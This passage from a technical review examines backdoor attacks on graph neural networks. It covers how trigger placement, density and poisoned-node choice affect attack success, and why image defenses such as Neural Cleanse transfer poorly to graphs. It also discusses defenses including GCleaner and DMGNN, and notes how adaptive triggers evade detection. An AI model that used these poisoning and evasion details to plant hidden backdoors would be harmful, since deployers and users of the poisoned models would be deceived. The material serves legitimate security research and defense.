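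The trigger has a density of 0.8, and the 13 most tightly connected users in a Twitter network may already be about that dense. Overwriting their connections would then change little that the GNN could detect. The trigger may also be hard to detect among the least connected users, because it gives them more neighbors and so makes them more like other users.

COLLAB fits this explanation less well. Its graphs have almost the same average density as Twitter's (0.51 and 0.52) and are only slightly larger, yet position made almost no difference. This may be because a paper with many authors connects all of them to one another, so the densest group in a collaboration network is often complete. A trigger with a density of 0.8 removes a fifth of those edges, and a group of coauthors with some edges missing between them is unusual. The ASR also had less room to vary on COLLAB, because the trigger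 already reached 0.52 there without poisoning. On Bitcoin, the difference between 0.78 and 0.83 amounts to only five or six graphs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that random placement gives the most stable results. They do not report the ASR of an unpoisoned model for each position, so some of the differences may arise because the trigger destroys more evidence for the true class in some positions than in others.

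*Boosting Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* proposes placing the trigger nodes far apart to spread the trigger's signal through more of the graph and to interfere with how the network combines information from the original substructures. For example, in a long chain of nodes, two adjacent trigger nodes can influence six nodes in a two-layer network, including themselves, while two distant ones can influence ten.

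### Dense and sparse host graphs

To test the effect of the host graph's density, Zhang and colleagues deleted random edges from the Twitter networks until their average density was between 0.1 and 0.5. The trigger had 13 nodes and a density of 0.3. The ASR tended to fall as the host graphs became denser, with a dip where their density matched the trigger's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the dip to the trigger being hard to distinguish from other subgraphs of the same density.

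A trigger of this size and density has about 23 edges. Thirteen random users have about 8 edges among them at a host density of 0.1, 23 at 0.3 and 39 at 0.5. The trigger therefore adds about 16 edges at 0.1, changes the number little at 0.3 and removes about 16 at 0.5. If only the size of this change mattered, the attack would work about equally well at 0.1 and 0.5.

The overall decline must have another cause. One possibility is that the trigger makes up a smaller share of a denser graph. Its 23 edges are about 12% of the edges in an average network at a density of 0.1, but only 2% at 0.5. Another possibility is that deleting edges removes information about whether an account is fake, which makes the classifier less accurate and so raises the baseline ASR. Separating these two effects would require the ASR of an unpoisoned model at each density.

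### Important and unimportant positions

Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, chose trigger positions by their importance to the classifier. They trained a clean network, then used GNNExplainer, which finds the small subgraph and the few features that most influence a prediction, to score the importance of every node in a graph. They then wrote a random trigger over either the most or the least important nodes.

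The tests used Mutagenicity, which contains 4,337 molecules, and a set of 995 Facebook activity networks. The trigger had a density of 0.8 and a fifth as many nodes as the average graph, and the attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Dataset and network | Random | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GIN | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.7 |
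| Mutagenicity, GraphSAGE | 79.7 | 73.6 | 82.2 |
| Facebook activity, GIN | 100 | 95.4 | 100 |
| Facebook activity, GraphSAGE | 64.2 | 67.2 | 69.6 |

Overwriting the most important nodes was less effective than overwriting the least important nodes in all four cases, although removing evidence for the true class might seem to help the attacker. Xu and colleagues suggest that losing the important structure makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the network uses more of its capacity to separate them and has less left for the trigger, but they did not test this. Intact evidence for the true class may also strengthen the backdoor during training, because the network can then fit a poisoned graph's false label only by giving the trigger more weight than that evidence.

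The differences are small compared with those on Twitter, perhaps because these triggers stand out almost anywhere. On Mutagenicity, the trigger joins six or seven atoms with 12 to 17 edges, while the average molecule has 31 edges in total. On the Facebook networks, the trigger has about 137 edges, half as many as the average network. The host graphs in both datasets have a density below 0.1.

Xu and colleagues recommend placing the trigger on the least important nodes, mainly because they expect a defender to have more trouble finding it there. They did not test this with a detector. A trigger with a density of 0.8 would probably be easy to find anywhere in a molecule.

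The same paper also tested a feature trigger on Cora and CiteSeer using GraphLIME, which explains a node's prediction by fitting a simpler model to its neighborhood. The attacker set 10% of a node's binary features to 1 and poisoned 15% of the training nodes. Against a graph attention network (GAT), the ASR was 84.1–86.0% on Cora and 95.3–96.4% on CiteSeer, whether the attacker chose the most important, least important or random features.

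### Why unimportant features can work better

Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, repeated the feature experiment with smaller triggers and tried to explain the result. They changed 5% of the features, poisoned 10% of the training nodes, and averaged ten runs. GNNExplainer ranked the features separately for each node. The results are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

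| Dataset and network | Most important features | Least important features |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.1 | 98.7 |
| Cora, GAT | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 98.5 | 99.9 |

To find out whether the backdoored network was responding to the trigger, they applied GNNExplainer again, this time to the backdoored network and the triggered test nodes. If T is the set of n features that carry the trigger and P is the set of n features that now matter most, the recall score is

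$$RS = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}$$

For example, if the trigger covers four features and three of them are among the four most influential, the score is 0.75. In most cases, nodes that the attack moved to the target class had much higher scores than nodes it did not move. Fewer nodes had low scores when the trigger was placed on the least important features, which fits the higher ASR of those triggers.

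The exception was the GCN on Cora with the trigger on the most important features, where the attack often failed on nodes with high scores. Because the trigger occupies the same features that identify the node's true class, Xu and colleagues suspected that a high score might reflect the network's use of the original evidence for that class rather than the trigger.

They checked this by doubling both sets to 2n features. If the network relies only on the trigger, doubling should halve the score, because the added features are irrelevant to its prediction. The scores of successfully attacked nodes fell by about half. Scores stayed high for the other nodes, all of which the network assigned to their original classes. This supports the idea that the trigger was competing with evidence for the true class in the same positions.

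A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that Cora's features are binary. A paper's most important features probably include words that it contains, which already have a value of 1. Setting features to 1 therefore changes only those for words the paper lacks. The trigger covers about 72 features and a typical paper has about 18 words, so up to a quarter of the trigger could have no effect.

These results seem to conflict with SPEAR, whose success depends partly on changing important features. But SPEAR adds real numbers of any size instead of setting values to 1, and it changes only about 29 features on Cora. It also ranks features for the graph as a whole, so the trigger has the same position in every node. An attacker who can change only a few features may need the ones the network is most sensitive to, while one who can change 72 has enough signal without them.

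### Which nodes should an attacker poison?

UGBA, the attack by Dai and colleagues, poisons nodes that are typical of their class, because a trigger that can override the evidence in typical nodes should also work on others. The attacker chooses these nodes from different groups, since poisoning many nearly identical nodes would waste the budget.

The attacker first trains a GCN on the clean labels and takes its internal vector $h_i$ for each unlabeled node. For every class except the target class, a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then divides the nodes that the GCN assigns to that class into groups. Each node gets the score

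$$m(v_i) = \lVert h_i - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v_i)$$

where $h_c$ is the center of the node's group, $\deg(v_i)$ is its number of neighbors and λ sets how much that number counts. Every group supplies the same number of poisoned nodes. With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv and 39 classes to draw from, this means about four per class.

A low score indicates a typical node with few neighbors, so the false label does little damage to clean nodes nearby. Dai and colleagues give these reasons for the formula, but in both the main text and the algorithm description they tell readers to select the nodes with the highest scores. If λ is 0.1, a node at a distance of 0.5 with three neighbors scores 0.8, and one at a distance of 2 with 20 neighbors scores 4. Choosing the highest score would select the atypical, well-connected node that the formula is meant to avoid, so "highest" is probably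 a mistake. Their released code includes lists of the selected nodes for each dataset, which a replication can use instead of the printed rule.

In an ablation on PubMed and OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues replaced this selection with random nodes. The ASR fell, both with and without defenses, and varied much more from run to run. They also compared UGBA with GBAST, an attack that poisons nodes with many neighbors and short paths to the rest of the graph. Against a GCN on PubMed, GBAST had an ASR of 55.1% and UGBA 96.3%. This comparison is weak evidence about node selection, because GBAST also uses a randomly generated subgraph as its trigger. In the same paper, random triggers on random nodes had an ASR of only 26% to 29% against a GCN on PubMed, so central nodes may have helped GBAST.

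A good trigger can also make up for poor node selection. In Pan and colleagues' budget experiment, GTA did slightly better than UGBA even with the smallest budget. If their version of GTA selects nodes at random, as Dai and colleagues' version does, UGBA gained no advantage from choosing nodes by clustering.

SPEAR follows nearly the opposite rule. It poisons uncertain nodes to avoid the competing evidence that Dai and colleagues want the trigger to overcome. Each rule did better than random selection in its own paper, but those results don't show which rule is better.

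The case for poisoning uncertain examples is stronger in clean-label attacks, because the network can usually classify typical members of the target class without learning the trigger. *Boosting Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* selects graphs that the model classifies with low confidence or often "forgets" (classifies correctly at one point in training and wrongly later).

### Layers and architectures

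Each added layer lets a trigger reach nodes one hop further away but reduces its share of the attacked node's vector. In the earlier example of a node with 14 other neighbors, a single trigger node supplies 6.3% of the attacked node's vector after one round of averaging, 3.5% after two, and 2.3% after three, if those neighbors have 14 neighbors each and share only the attacked node as a common neighbor. An attacker therefore needs a stronger trigger to change the attacked node's prediction in a deeper network.

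In the node-classification experiments of Xi and colleagues, adding layers to the model also changes the test, because each added layer increases the number of nodes whose predictions the attack must change.

Xi and colleagues tested GTA on three architectures so that the results would not depend on one of them. However, they used only one architecture for each task, so the effect of the architecture cannot be separated from that of the data. They attribute GTA's lower ASR on Facebook than on Bitcoin to Facebook's binary features, but the Bitcoin model was a GAT and the Facebook model was GraphSAGE, the architecture on which GTA later did worst in Dai and colleagues' tests on OGB-arxiv.

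Training several architectures on the same poisoned graph gives a fairer comparison. Dai et al. and Pan et al. both did this, using a GCN as the attacker's surrogate. The table gives the ASR in percent on OGB-arxiv without a defense.

| Attack | Tested by | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Dai and colleagues | 75.2 | 94.3 | 55.5 |
| GTA | Pan and colleagues | 92.7 | 90.7 | 96.6 |
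| UGBA | Dai and colleagues | 98.8 | 100 | 91.0 |
| UGBA | Pan and colleagues | 99.1 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| DPGBA | Pan and colleagues | 96.8 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| SPEAR | Pan and colleagues | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.9 |

GraphSAGE is the hardest network to attack with GTA in the first study and the easiest in the second. Dai and colleagues poisoned 160 nodes and Pan and colleagues 565, so the larger budget may have removed most of GraphSAGE's resistance. The budget does not explain why GAT became harder to attack.

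The order also changes between datasets. In Dai and colleagues' tests, GTA's ASR against a GAT was only 72.3% on Cora and 66.2% on Flickr, compared with almost 99% or higher against the other two networks. The standard deviations were 28 and 35 points, so the attack must have failed badly in some of the five runs. Evidently, a GAT does not always learn to give trigger nodes a large weight.

DPGBA's attack success rate drops most consistently when the attack is transferred to other architectures. On Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv, it was 3.5 to 6.7 points lower against GAT and GraphSAGE than against a GCN, while SPEAR's fell by less than a point on each dataset. DPGBA's extra loss term fits the triggers to the surrogate's internal vectors, which may tie them more closely to that architecture.

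Pan and colleagues also report an ASR of 100% against a GAT on Flickr for all four attacks, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the GAT's clean accuracy was only 40.05% to 40.35%. The upper figure is the same as in the DShield experiments on Flickr in which the model apparently assigned nearly all nodes to one class. A trigger can more easily change the predictions of a GAT that has learned little about Flickr beyond its largest class.

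Architecture can matter more in graph classification. In the 2021 experiments by Xu and colleagues, randomly placed triggers had an ASR of 98% against GIN and 80% against GraphSAGE on Mutagenicity, and 100% and 64% on the Facebook networks. They suggest that GIN represents graphs more precisely. GIN adds up the vectors of a node's neighbors, so the result depends on how many neighbors the node has. Averaging the vectors instead gives the same result for three identical neighbors as for ten, which loses much of the signal from an unusually dense trigger.

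### How well does a poisoned node fit its neighborhood?

Pan and colleagues describe the relationship between a trigger and its surroundings by feature-based homophily, the measure on which they built their defense, CoGBD. For a node v, it is

$$\mathcal{H}(v) = \text{sim}\left(x_v, \; \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right)$$

where AGGR combines the neighbors' features, for example by averaging them, and sim is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity.

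Feature triggers and subgraph triggers can both affect how similar a node is to its neighbors. Suppose a node has the features (1, 0) and its three neighbors have (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The neighbors' average is (1, 0.33), and its cosine similarity to the node is 0.95. A feature trigger that changes the node's features to (1, 3) lowers the similarity to 0.60. A subgraph trigger that instead attaches a new neighbor with the features (0, 4) lowers it to 0.51.

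The table gives the average values that Pan and colleagues measured with cosine similarity on the poisoned graphs.

| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (subgraph attacks) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| GTA, poisoned nodes | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| GTA, trigger nodes | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| UGBA, poisoned nodes | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
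| UGBA, trigger nodes | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA, poisoned nodes | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| DPGBA, trigger nodes | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Clean (SPEAR) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| SPEAR, poisoned nodes | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The averages for poisoned and trigger nodes are below those for clean nodes in every case. DPGBA's trigger nodes have low values even though the attacker trained them to resemble real nodes. They do resemble nodes found in the graph, but they don't fit the positions where the attacker put them.

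The host graph's homophily does not seem to limit attacks on an undefended model. It ranges from 0.18 on Cora to 0.83 on OGB-arxiv, but all four attacks had an ASR above 92% against a GCN on every dataset. Homophily matters more for detection, since a mismatched node is easier to notice where most nodes closely resemble their neighbors.

### Must every effective attack lower homophily?

Pan and colleagues also present a theorem that, for any effective graph backdoor attack, the average homophily of the poisoned nodes $V_B$ is lower than that of the clean nodes $V_C$:

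$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim V_B}[\mathcal{H}(v)] < \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V_C}[\mathcal{H}(v)]$$

The proof uses a GNN without nonlinear functions. Moving node v's vector in the direction $g_v = w_{y_t} - \bar{w}_v$ makes the target class more likely. $w_{y_t}$ holds the classifier's weights for the target class, and $\bar{w}_v$ is the average of the weights for all classes, weighted by the network's current predictions for v. An effective trigger has to move the vector at least partly in this direction.

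For feature triggers, the proof assumes that the neighbors of poisoned nodes point away from $g_v$ on average, so moving a node toward the target class makes it less like its neighbors. The assumption is reasonable when the attacker poisons nodes from other classes, but doubtful for clean-label attacks, where the poisoned nodes already belong to the target class and many of their neighbors probably do too.

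The proof also assumes that the rest of the feature change does not make the node more similar to its neighbors, on the grounds that a rational attacker has no incentive to add such a change. But an attacker who wants to avoid detection does have that incentive. For example, Xia and colleagues' clean-label attack has a loss term that rewards similarity to the neighbors.

For subgraph triggers, the proof assumes that an effective attack lowers the similarity between a node and its neighborhood by some positive amount, which is most of what it was supposed to prove. It also assumes that clean nodes have at least the average homophily of the whole graph. If every node is either clean or poisoned, this is equivalent to assuming that poisoned nodes have no higher homophily than clean ones, which is the theorem's conclusion except that the theorem also rules out a tie.

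The theorem and the table also use different similarity measures, the inner product and cosine similarity respectively. The inner product multiplies matching features and adds up the results, so it increases with the size of the features. In the example above, changing the node from (1, 0) to (1, 3) lowers the cosine similarity but raises the inner product from 1 to 2. With unscaled binary features, switching a value from 0 to 1 can never lower the inner product with the neighbors' average. The feature triggers of Xu and colleagues switch values in this way, and they succeeded on 90% to 99.9% of nodes.

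Even if a trigger lowers a node's homophily, the node may have started above the average for clean nodes. UGBA could select such nodes because it prefers typical ones, while the uncertain nodes SPEAR selects may have fit their neighborhoods badly before the attack. The poisoned nodes' homophily before the attack would show how much of the gap comes from the trigger and how much from node selection.

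UGBA has the smallest gap between trigger nodes and clean nodes, with values of 0.80 and 0.83 on OGB-arxiv and 0.16 and 0.18 on Cora. Pan and colleagues argue that a gap remains because UGBA makes a trigger node similar only to the node it is attached to, not to the other trigger nodes around it. But UGBA's similarity loss also covers the edges inside the trigger.

If every edge of a trigger node meets UGBA's similarity threshold, the node's cosine similarity to the average of its neighbors must meet it too. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 on Cora, PubMed and Flickr, but the trigger nodes' measured similarities average only 0.16, 0.20 and 0.28. The generator evidently missed the threshold in these runs, which is possible because the loss penalizes violations but does not prevent them. If it had met the threshold, the trigger nodes would have been more similar to their neighbors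 than clean nodes are, instead of less.

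## Why does trigger inversion, developed for images, fit graphs poorly?

A defender who downloads a trained model may have no poisoned examples to inspect, only the model's weights and a few clean inputs. Trigger inversion is a way to look for a backdoor under these conditions. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to that class, and suspects any class that needs an unusually small change. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed the best-known version, *Neural Cleanse*, for image classifiers. Researchers still use it on images, for instance in *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), a paper on an attack against image models.

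### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse takes each class in turn as a possible target class $y_t$ and looks for a trigger made of two parts. A pattern Δ holds a color for every pixel, and a mask m holds a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original pixel:

$$x'_{ij} = (1 - m_{ij})\, x_{ij} + m_{ij}\, \Delta_{ij}$$

Over a set X of clean images, the search minimizes

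$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\left(y_t, f(x')\right) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term falls as the model classifies more images as $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which approximates the number of altered pixels. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. Because the mask is continuous, gradient descent can adjust all the pixels at once instead of trying trigger positions one by one.

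The defender then compares the mask sizes of the classes. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. Suppose five classes need masks of size 10, 60, 80, 100 and 120. The median is 80, the distances from it are 70, 20, 0, 20 and 40, and their median is 20. The first class has an index of 70/(1.4826 × 20) = 2.4. The method flags any class with a mask smaller than the median and an index above 2.

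Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that classified digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. The method also flagged 23 uninfected classes in a face model with 1,283 classes.

Trigger inversion may recover a different trigger from the one the attacker planted. In one face model, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found one less than a tenth that size in a different part of the image. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse also found triggers with high success rates for classes that nobody had poisoned, including a pattern resembling an airplane that made the model classify images as "airplane". A working trigger is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if it is also unusually small.

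### Where graphs break the assumptions

The mask used in trigger inversion has one entry per pixel, so all images must have the same size, and a given position must correspond across images. Graphs meet neither condition. A mask for the adjacency matrix of a 20-node graph has 400 entries and does not fit a 15-node graph. Even when two graphs both have 20 nodes, the numbering is arbitrary, so node 7 in one molecule need not correspond to node 7 in another.

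Gradient descent also needs values that can change by small amounts, but an edge is either present or absent. A defender can search with edge strengths between 0 and 1 and round them afterwards, but the rounded trigger may not work. For example, if all six possible edges among four nodes end up with a strength of 0.4, the network receives a total edge strength of 2.4 during the search, but rounding at 0.5 removes them all.

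Neural Cleanse also assumes that one pattern works on every input, whereas attacks such as GTA generate a different trigger for each graph. Attacks also differ in what they change, such as edges or features, so a search that covers only edges can miss a feature trigger.

The outlier test can never flag a two-class model, whether for images or graphs, and many graph-classification benchmarks, including AIDS, Twitter and the Bitcoin transaction graphs, have only two classes. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67.

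Having more classes does not help detection if the attacker infects several of them. On a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, Wang and colleagues found detection very difficult once more than eight were infected. *Multi-Targeted Graph Backdoor Attack* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) describes BadImplant, a graph attack that infects several classes. In a dataset with six classes, such as ENZYMES, two infected classes are already a third of the total.

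Graph triggers also tend to be large relative to the input. Neural Cleanse failed to detect a square trigger on traffic signs once it exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, and the limit on digits was 18%. The random subgraph trigger of 2021 uses 20% of an average graph's nodes by default, which exceeds both limits. Shares of pixels and nodes are not strictly comparable, but on graphs a defender has less reason to expect the trigger to be much smaller than the changes that would fool a clean model.

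### How large is the search?

In a graph of 20 nodes, an attacker can choose the four nodes to overwrite in $\binom{20}{4}$ = 4,845 ways, and the six pairs among them can be connected in $2^6$ = 64 ways. This gives 310,080 combinations for one graph, or 31 million for a set of 100 graphs, all of which a defender with a small GNN could test.

Trying every combination soon becomes impossible with larger triggers and node features. If each trigger node can be one of ten kinds of atom, the number of combinations for a single graph rises to 3.1 billion. A 13-node trigger in a 63-node Twitter network has about 10 trillion possible placements and $3 \times 10^{23}$ edge patterns. Xi and colleagues faced the same problem when designing their attack, GTA. They call the search space prohibitive, so GTA considers only the subgraph most similar to the trigger.

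In node classification, the search is much smaller because the attacker attaches the trigger to the target node, so the defender knows where to put it. Three new nodes have eight possible edge patterns among themselves and seven ways to connect to the target, for 56 combinations. Most of the difficulty is then in finding the trigger nodes' features, which gradient descent can optimize if they are continuous.

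### An adaptation for graphs

To test whether inversion could expose GTA, Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to graph classification. They replaced the size of the mask with the cost of substituting a trigger $g_t$ for a subgraph g:

$$\Delta(g_t, g) = \lVert (X_{v_1}, \ldots, X_{v_n}) - (X_{u_1}, \ldots, X_{u_n}) \rVert_1$$

The trigger has nodes $v_1$ to $v_n$, the subgraph it replaces has nodes $u_1$ to $u_n$, and each vector X describes a node's connections and features. The distance between the trigger and the subgraph is the sum of the absolute differences between their vectors, so it depends on the units. Measuring one feature in grams instead of kilograms would make its contribution a thousand times larger, while the contribution of the edges would stay the same. Pixels do not have this problem because they all share one scale.

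For each class y, the search looks for the trigger that makes the model classify graphs from the other class as y at the lowest total cost, using the lowest-cost effective placement in each graph. Xi and colleagues ran this search with three definitions of a trigger. In the first, the trigger has the same edges and features in every graph. In the second, only the features can differ between graphs, and in the third, both can.

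The trigger search covered four models, one clean and three backdoored, and used 100 molecules from each of the two classes in the toxic-molecule dataset. All three attacks targeted class 1. Costs fell as the trigger definition became more adaptive, and they differed between the classes even in the clean model. They differed markedly between classes for the two attacks with universal triggers, but GTA's costs were much like the clean model's.

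Xi and colleagues then compared the costs of reaching the two classes using a one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Each class has a curve showing the share of graphs that can be moved into it at or below each cost, and the test measures the largest gap between the two curves in one direction. The table gives the p-values.

| What graphs share in the search | Clean model | Universal, complete | Universal, optimized | GTA |
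|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and features | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Edges only | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Neither | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 0.084 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The null hypothesis in the table is that the target class is easier to reach, which is the sign of a backdoor. A small p-value is therefore evidence that this sign is absent. The p-values are small for the clean model and GTA, but not for the two universal attacks.

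A large p-value means only that the data are consistent with the target class having a lower cost. Two classes with identical costs would also give a large p-value. A direct test would start from the hypothesis that the target class's cost is no lower and treat a small p-value as evidence of a backdoor. The plotted costs support the claim that universal triggers leave an asymmetry better than this test does.

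The small p-values support a stronger conclusion than "no backdoor found", because they imply a large gap between the two classes even in the clean model. If each sample contains 100 graphs, the p-value is roughly $e^{-100D^2}$, where D is the gap between the curves. This gives gaps of about 0.44, 0.49 and 0.33 for the clean model under the three definitions, and 0.38, 0.54 and 0.26 for GTA. At some cost level, the share of graphs that could be moved was therefore 26 to 54 percentage points lower for class 1 than for class 0. The differences between GTA and the clean model are below 0.07 and go in both directions, so they could be chance. For the universal attacks, the gap is at most 0.16.

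This also means that class 0 is easier to reach in the clean model, so a defender who did not know the target might suspect a backdoor in a model that has none. Even a universal trigger stands out only when compared with a clean model for the same task, and someone who downloads a model because they cannot train one will rarely have a clean model to compare.

Xi and colleagues suggest that the search misses GTA because each graph may have its own shortcut to the target class. But their third definition allowed a separate trigger for each graph and still did not expose the attack. Allowing separate triggers probably also makes clean models look vulnerable, because the search then amounts to an ordinary evasion attack, which works on clean models too.

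### Searching by internal vectors

*No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents GCleaner, a method for repairing backdoored graph classifiers. GCleaner looks for a trigger that makes different graphs produce similar vectors inside the model, and does not measure the size of the change. In four backdoored models, the average cosine similarity between graphs was 0.42 to 0.50 without the trigger and 0.79 to 0.91 with it. In a clean model, adding a trigger raised it only from 0.37 to 0.42.

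The defender needs the model and a few clean graphs, but not the target class or the size of the trigger. GNNExplainer picks the least important nodes in each graph, and a small generator, built like UGBA's, replaces them with a trigger based on their features. The defender trains the generator until pairs of triggered graphs exceed a similarity threshold. (The printed loss has an extra minus sign and would reward dissimilar graphs.) The defender then trains the model to give the same output with and without the recovered trigger.

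This design avoids several of the obstacles above. The generator works on graphs of any size, the explanation method determines where the trigger goes, and the trigger can differ between graphs. The design also works for two-class models because it doesn't compare classes. However, GCleaner does not test whether a model has a backdoor.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the defense on four datasets against SBA, GTA, a trigger that uses motifs, and the attack that places triggers by node importance. Using clean data equal to 3% of the dataset, it reduced the attack success rate from 77–100% to below 7% in all 16 cases. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points.

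GCleaner's results on Bitcoin are weaker evidence than they seem. Its ASR was between 0% and 3.4%, with a clean accuracy of about 68%. But 72% of the dataset's 1,174 graphs belong to class 0 and the target was class 1, so a model that assigned every graph to class 0 would have an ASR of 0% and a higher accuracy than the repaired model. The AIDS results are better evidence because accuracy remained around 95%.

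It is less clear whether GCleaner recovers the attacker's trigger. To check, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's vectors for graphs carrying the original trigger with its vectors for graphs carrying the recovered one. They also tried placing the recovered trigger on random nodes instead of the least important ones. The table gives the vector similarity and the ASR (in percent) after repair, apparently for the AIDS dataset.

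| Attack | Random: similarity | Random: ASR left | Least important: similarity | Least important: ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0.69 | 15.3 | 0.63 | 6.6 |
| GTA | 0.81 | 17.5 | 0.62 | 2.0 |
| Placed by importance | 0.76 | 19.1 | 0.69 | 6.8 |
| Motif | 0.56 | 30.8 | 0.64 | 4.1 |

For three of the four attacks, random placement gave a closer match to the original trigger but a worse repair. The repair evidently doesn't depend on similarity to the attacker's trigger. The recovered triggers succeeded on 80% to 100% of graphs, but a clean class can also have an effective trigger, as the airplane pattern showed.

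The repair may work mainly by making the model less sensitive to large changes in unimportant nodes. In another experiment that fits this explanation, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues repaired the AIDS models using chemical compounds from another dataset, or even COLLAB's collaboration networks, and the ASR fell to between 9% and 13%. They describe recovery in this case as finding a general perturbation that biases the model. The unrelated data reduced clean accuracy more, to between 88% and 93%.

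An attacker who knows about GCleaner could try to make triggered graphs produce dissimilar vectors. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added this aim to an attack on the AIDS dataset, the attack could not keep both a high ASR and a high clean accuracy. They argue that pushing triggered graphs apart also pushes them away from the target class. They did not test a milder version, in which triggered graphs vary only as much as real target-class graphs do, nor did they test clean-label attacks, pure feature triggers or node classification.

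### Finding a trigger that is already there

A defender who has the poisoned training graph can search it for the trigger instead of reconstructing the trigger. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to an input that change the model's prediction. If the model assigns a node to the target class only because of a trigger, the smallest such change should be to remove the trigger.

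DMGNN generates these changes by graph diffusion. It adds and deletes edges at random in a series of steps and trains a second network to turn the noisy graph back into a plausible one. One part of the loss keeps the result close to the original graph. The other is $-\log(1 - p)$, where p is the probability that the classifier still gives the original prediction. This term is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1, so minimizing it favors graphs that change the prediction.

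The defender also has to identify the target class. If they have picked the right one, adding the recovered subgraphs to nodes from other classes should consistently make the model assign those nodes to it. DMGNN then samples more explanations, keeps those that point to the target class with a confidence of at least 0.9, and deletes the best match from the data.

In node classification on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, DMGNN cut the attack success rate (ASR) of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA from 86–96% to 0.5–2.5%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points. When the part of the loss that changes the prediction was removed, DPGBA still had an ASR of 71.8% on OGB-arxiv, so optimizing only for resemblance to the original graph is not enough to find these triggers.

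The remaining ASR on PubMed is surprisingly low, at 0.9% to 2.1%. The defended model still misclassified about one in six clean nodes, and PubMed has only three classes, so nearly all of these errors would have to be predictions of a non-target class. DMGNN may count nodes differently from other studies, or the model may rarely predict the target class by mistake.

DMGNN's task is much easier than inversion. A typical OGB-arxiv node with a UGBA trigger has about 15 edges, and deleting the right one disconnects the whole trigger, whereas Neural Cleanse has to construct a trigger without seeing an example. DMGNN's diffusion changes only edges, so it cannot remove a feature trigger such as SPEAR's.

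*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang et al., 2026) also looks for trigger nodes in the poisoned graph, using two signs. Hidden parts of a trigger are easier to reconstruct from the rest than parts of an ordinary subgraph, and masking trigger nodes changes the model's predictions more. The paper reports both signs on OGB-arxiv with 565 three-node triggers from GTA and DPGBA. A 2024 survey of graph backdoors by Yang et al. listed reverse engineering without training data as future work, but no method from 2025 or 2026 appears to recover a graph trigger from the model alone.

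### Which obstacles are fundamental?

Trigger inversion can fit node classification when the trigger is in the node features. Every node in OGB-arxiv has the same 128 features in the same order, so a defender can use a mask and a pattern much as for an image. The dataset's 40 classes are enough for the outlier test. The clean-label attack by Xia and colleagues uses one universal trigger, as Neural Cleanse assumes, and SPEAR changes the same features in every node.

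The defender would need to limit the feature values, though. Unlike pixel brightness, a real-valued feature may have no maximum, and a large enough change to one feature can send almost any node to whichever class gives that feature the most weight. A one-feature mask would then be enough for many clean classes. Restricting the pattern to values that occur in the graph would prevent this, but would also rule out SPEAR's trigger if that trigger relies on more extreme values.

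Several other obstacles come from the implementation. Attackers already train generators that produce discrete edges for graphs of different sizes, and defenders can do the same, as GCleaner shows. When there are only two classes, a defender who can get a clean reference model can use it instead of the outlier test. In graph classification, the problem of where to place the trigger comes from the data and is harder to avoid, because nodes in different graphs have no shared positions. Explanation methods narrow the search, but an attacker may have put the trigger outside the nodes they highlight.

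Adaptive triggers are the most fundamental obstacle, and they also hinder inversion on images. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) found that Neural Cleanse fails when the trigger works on only one source class. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that existing methods assume a static pattern and miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. In *UNICORN* (2023), Wang, Mei and colleagues propose a more general search that covers several kinds of image trigger.

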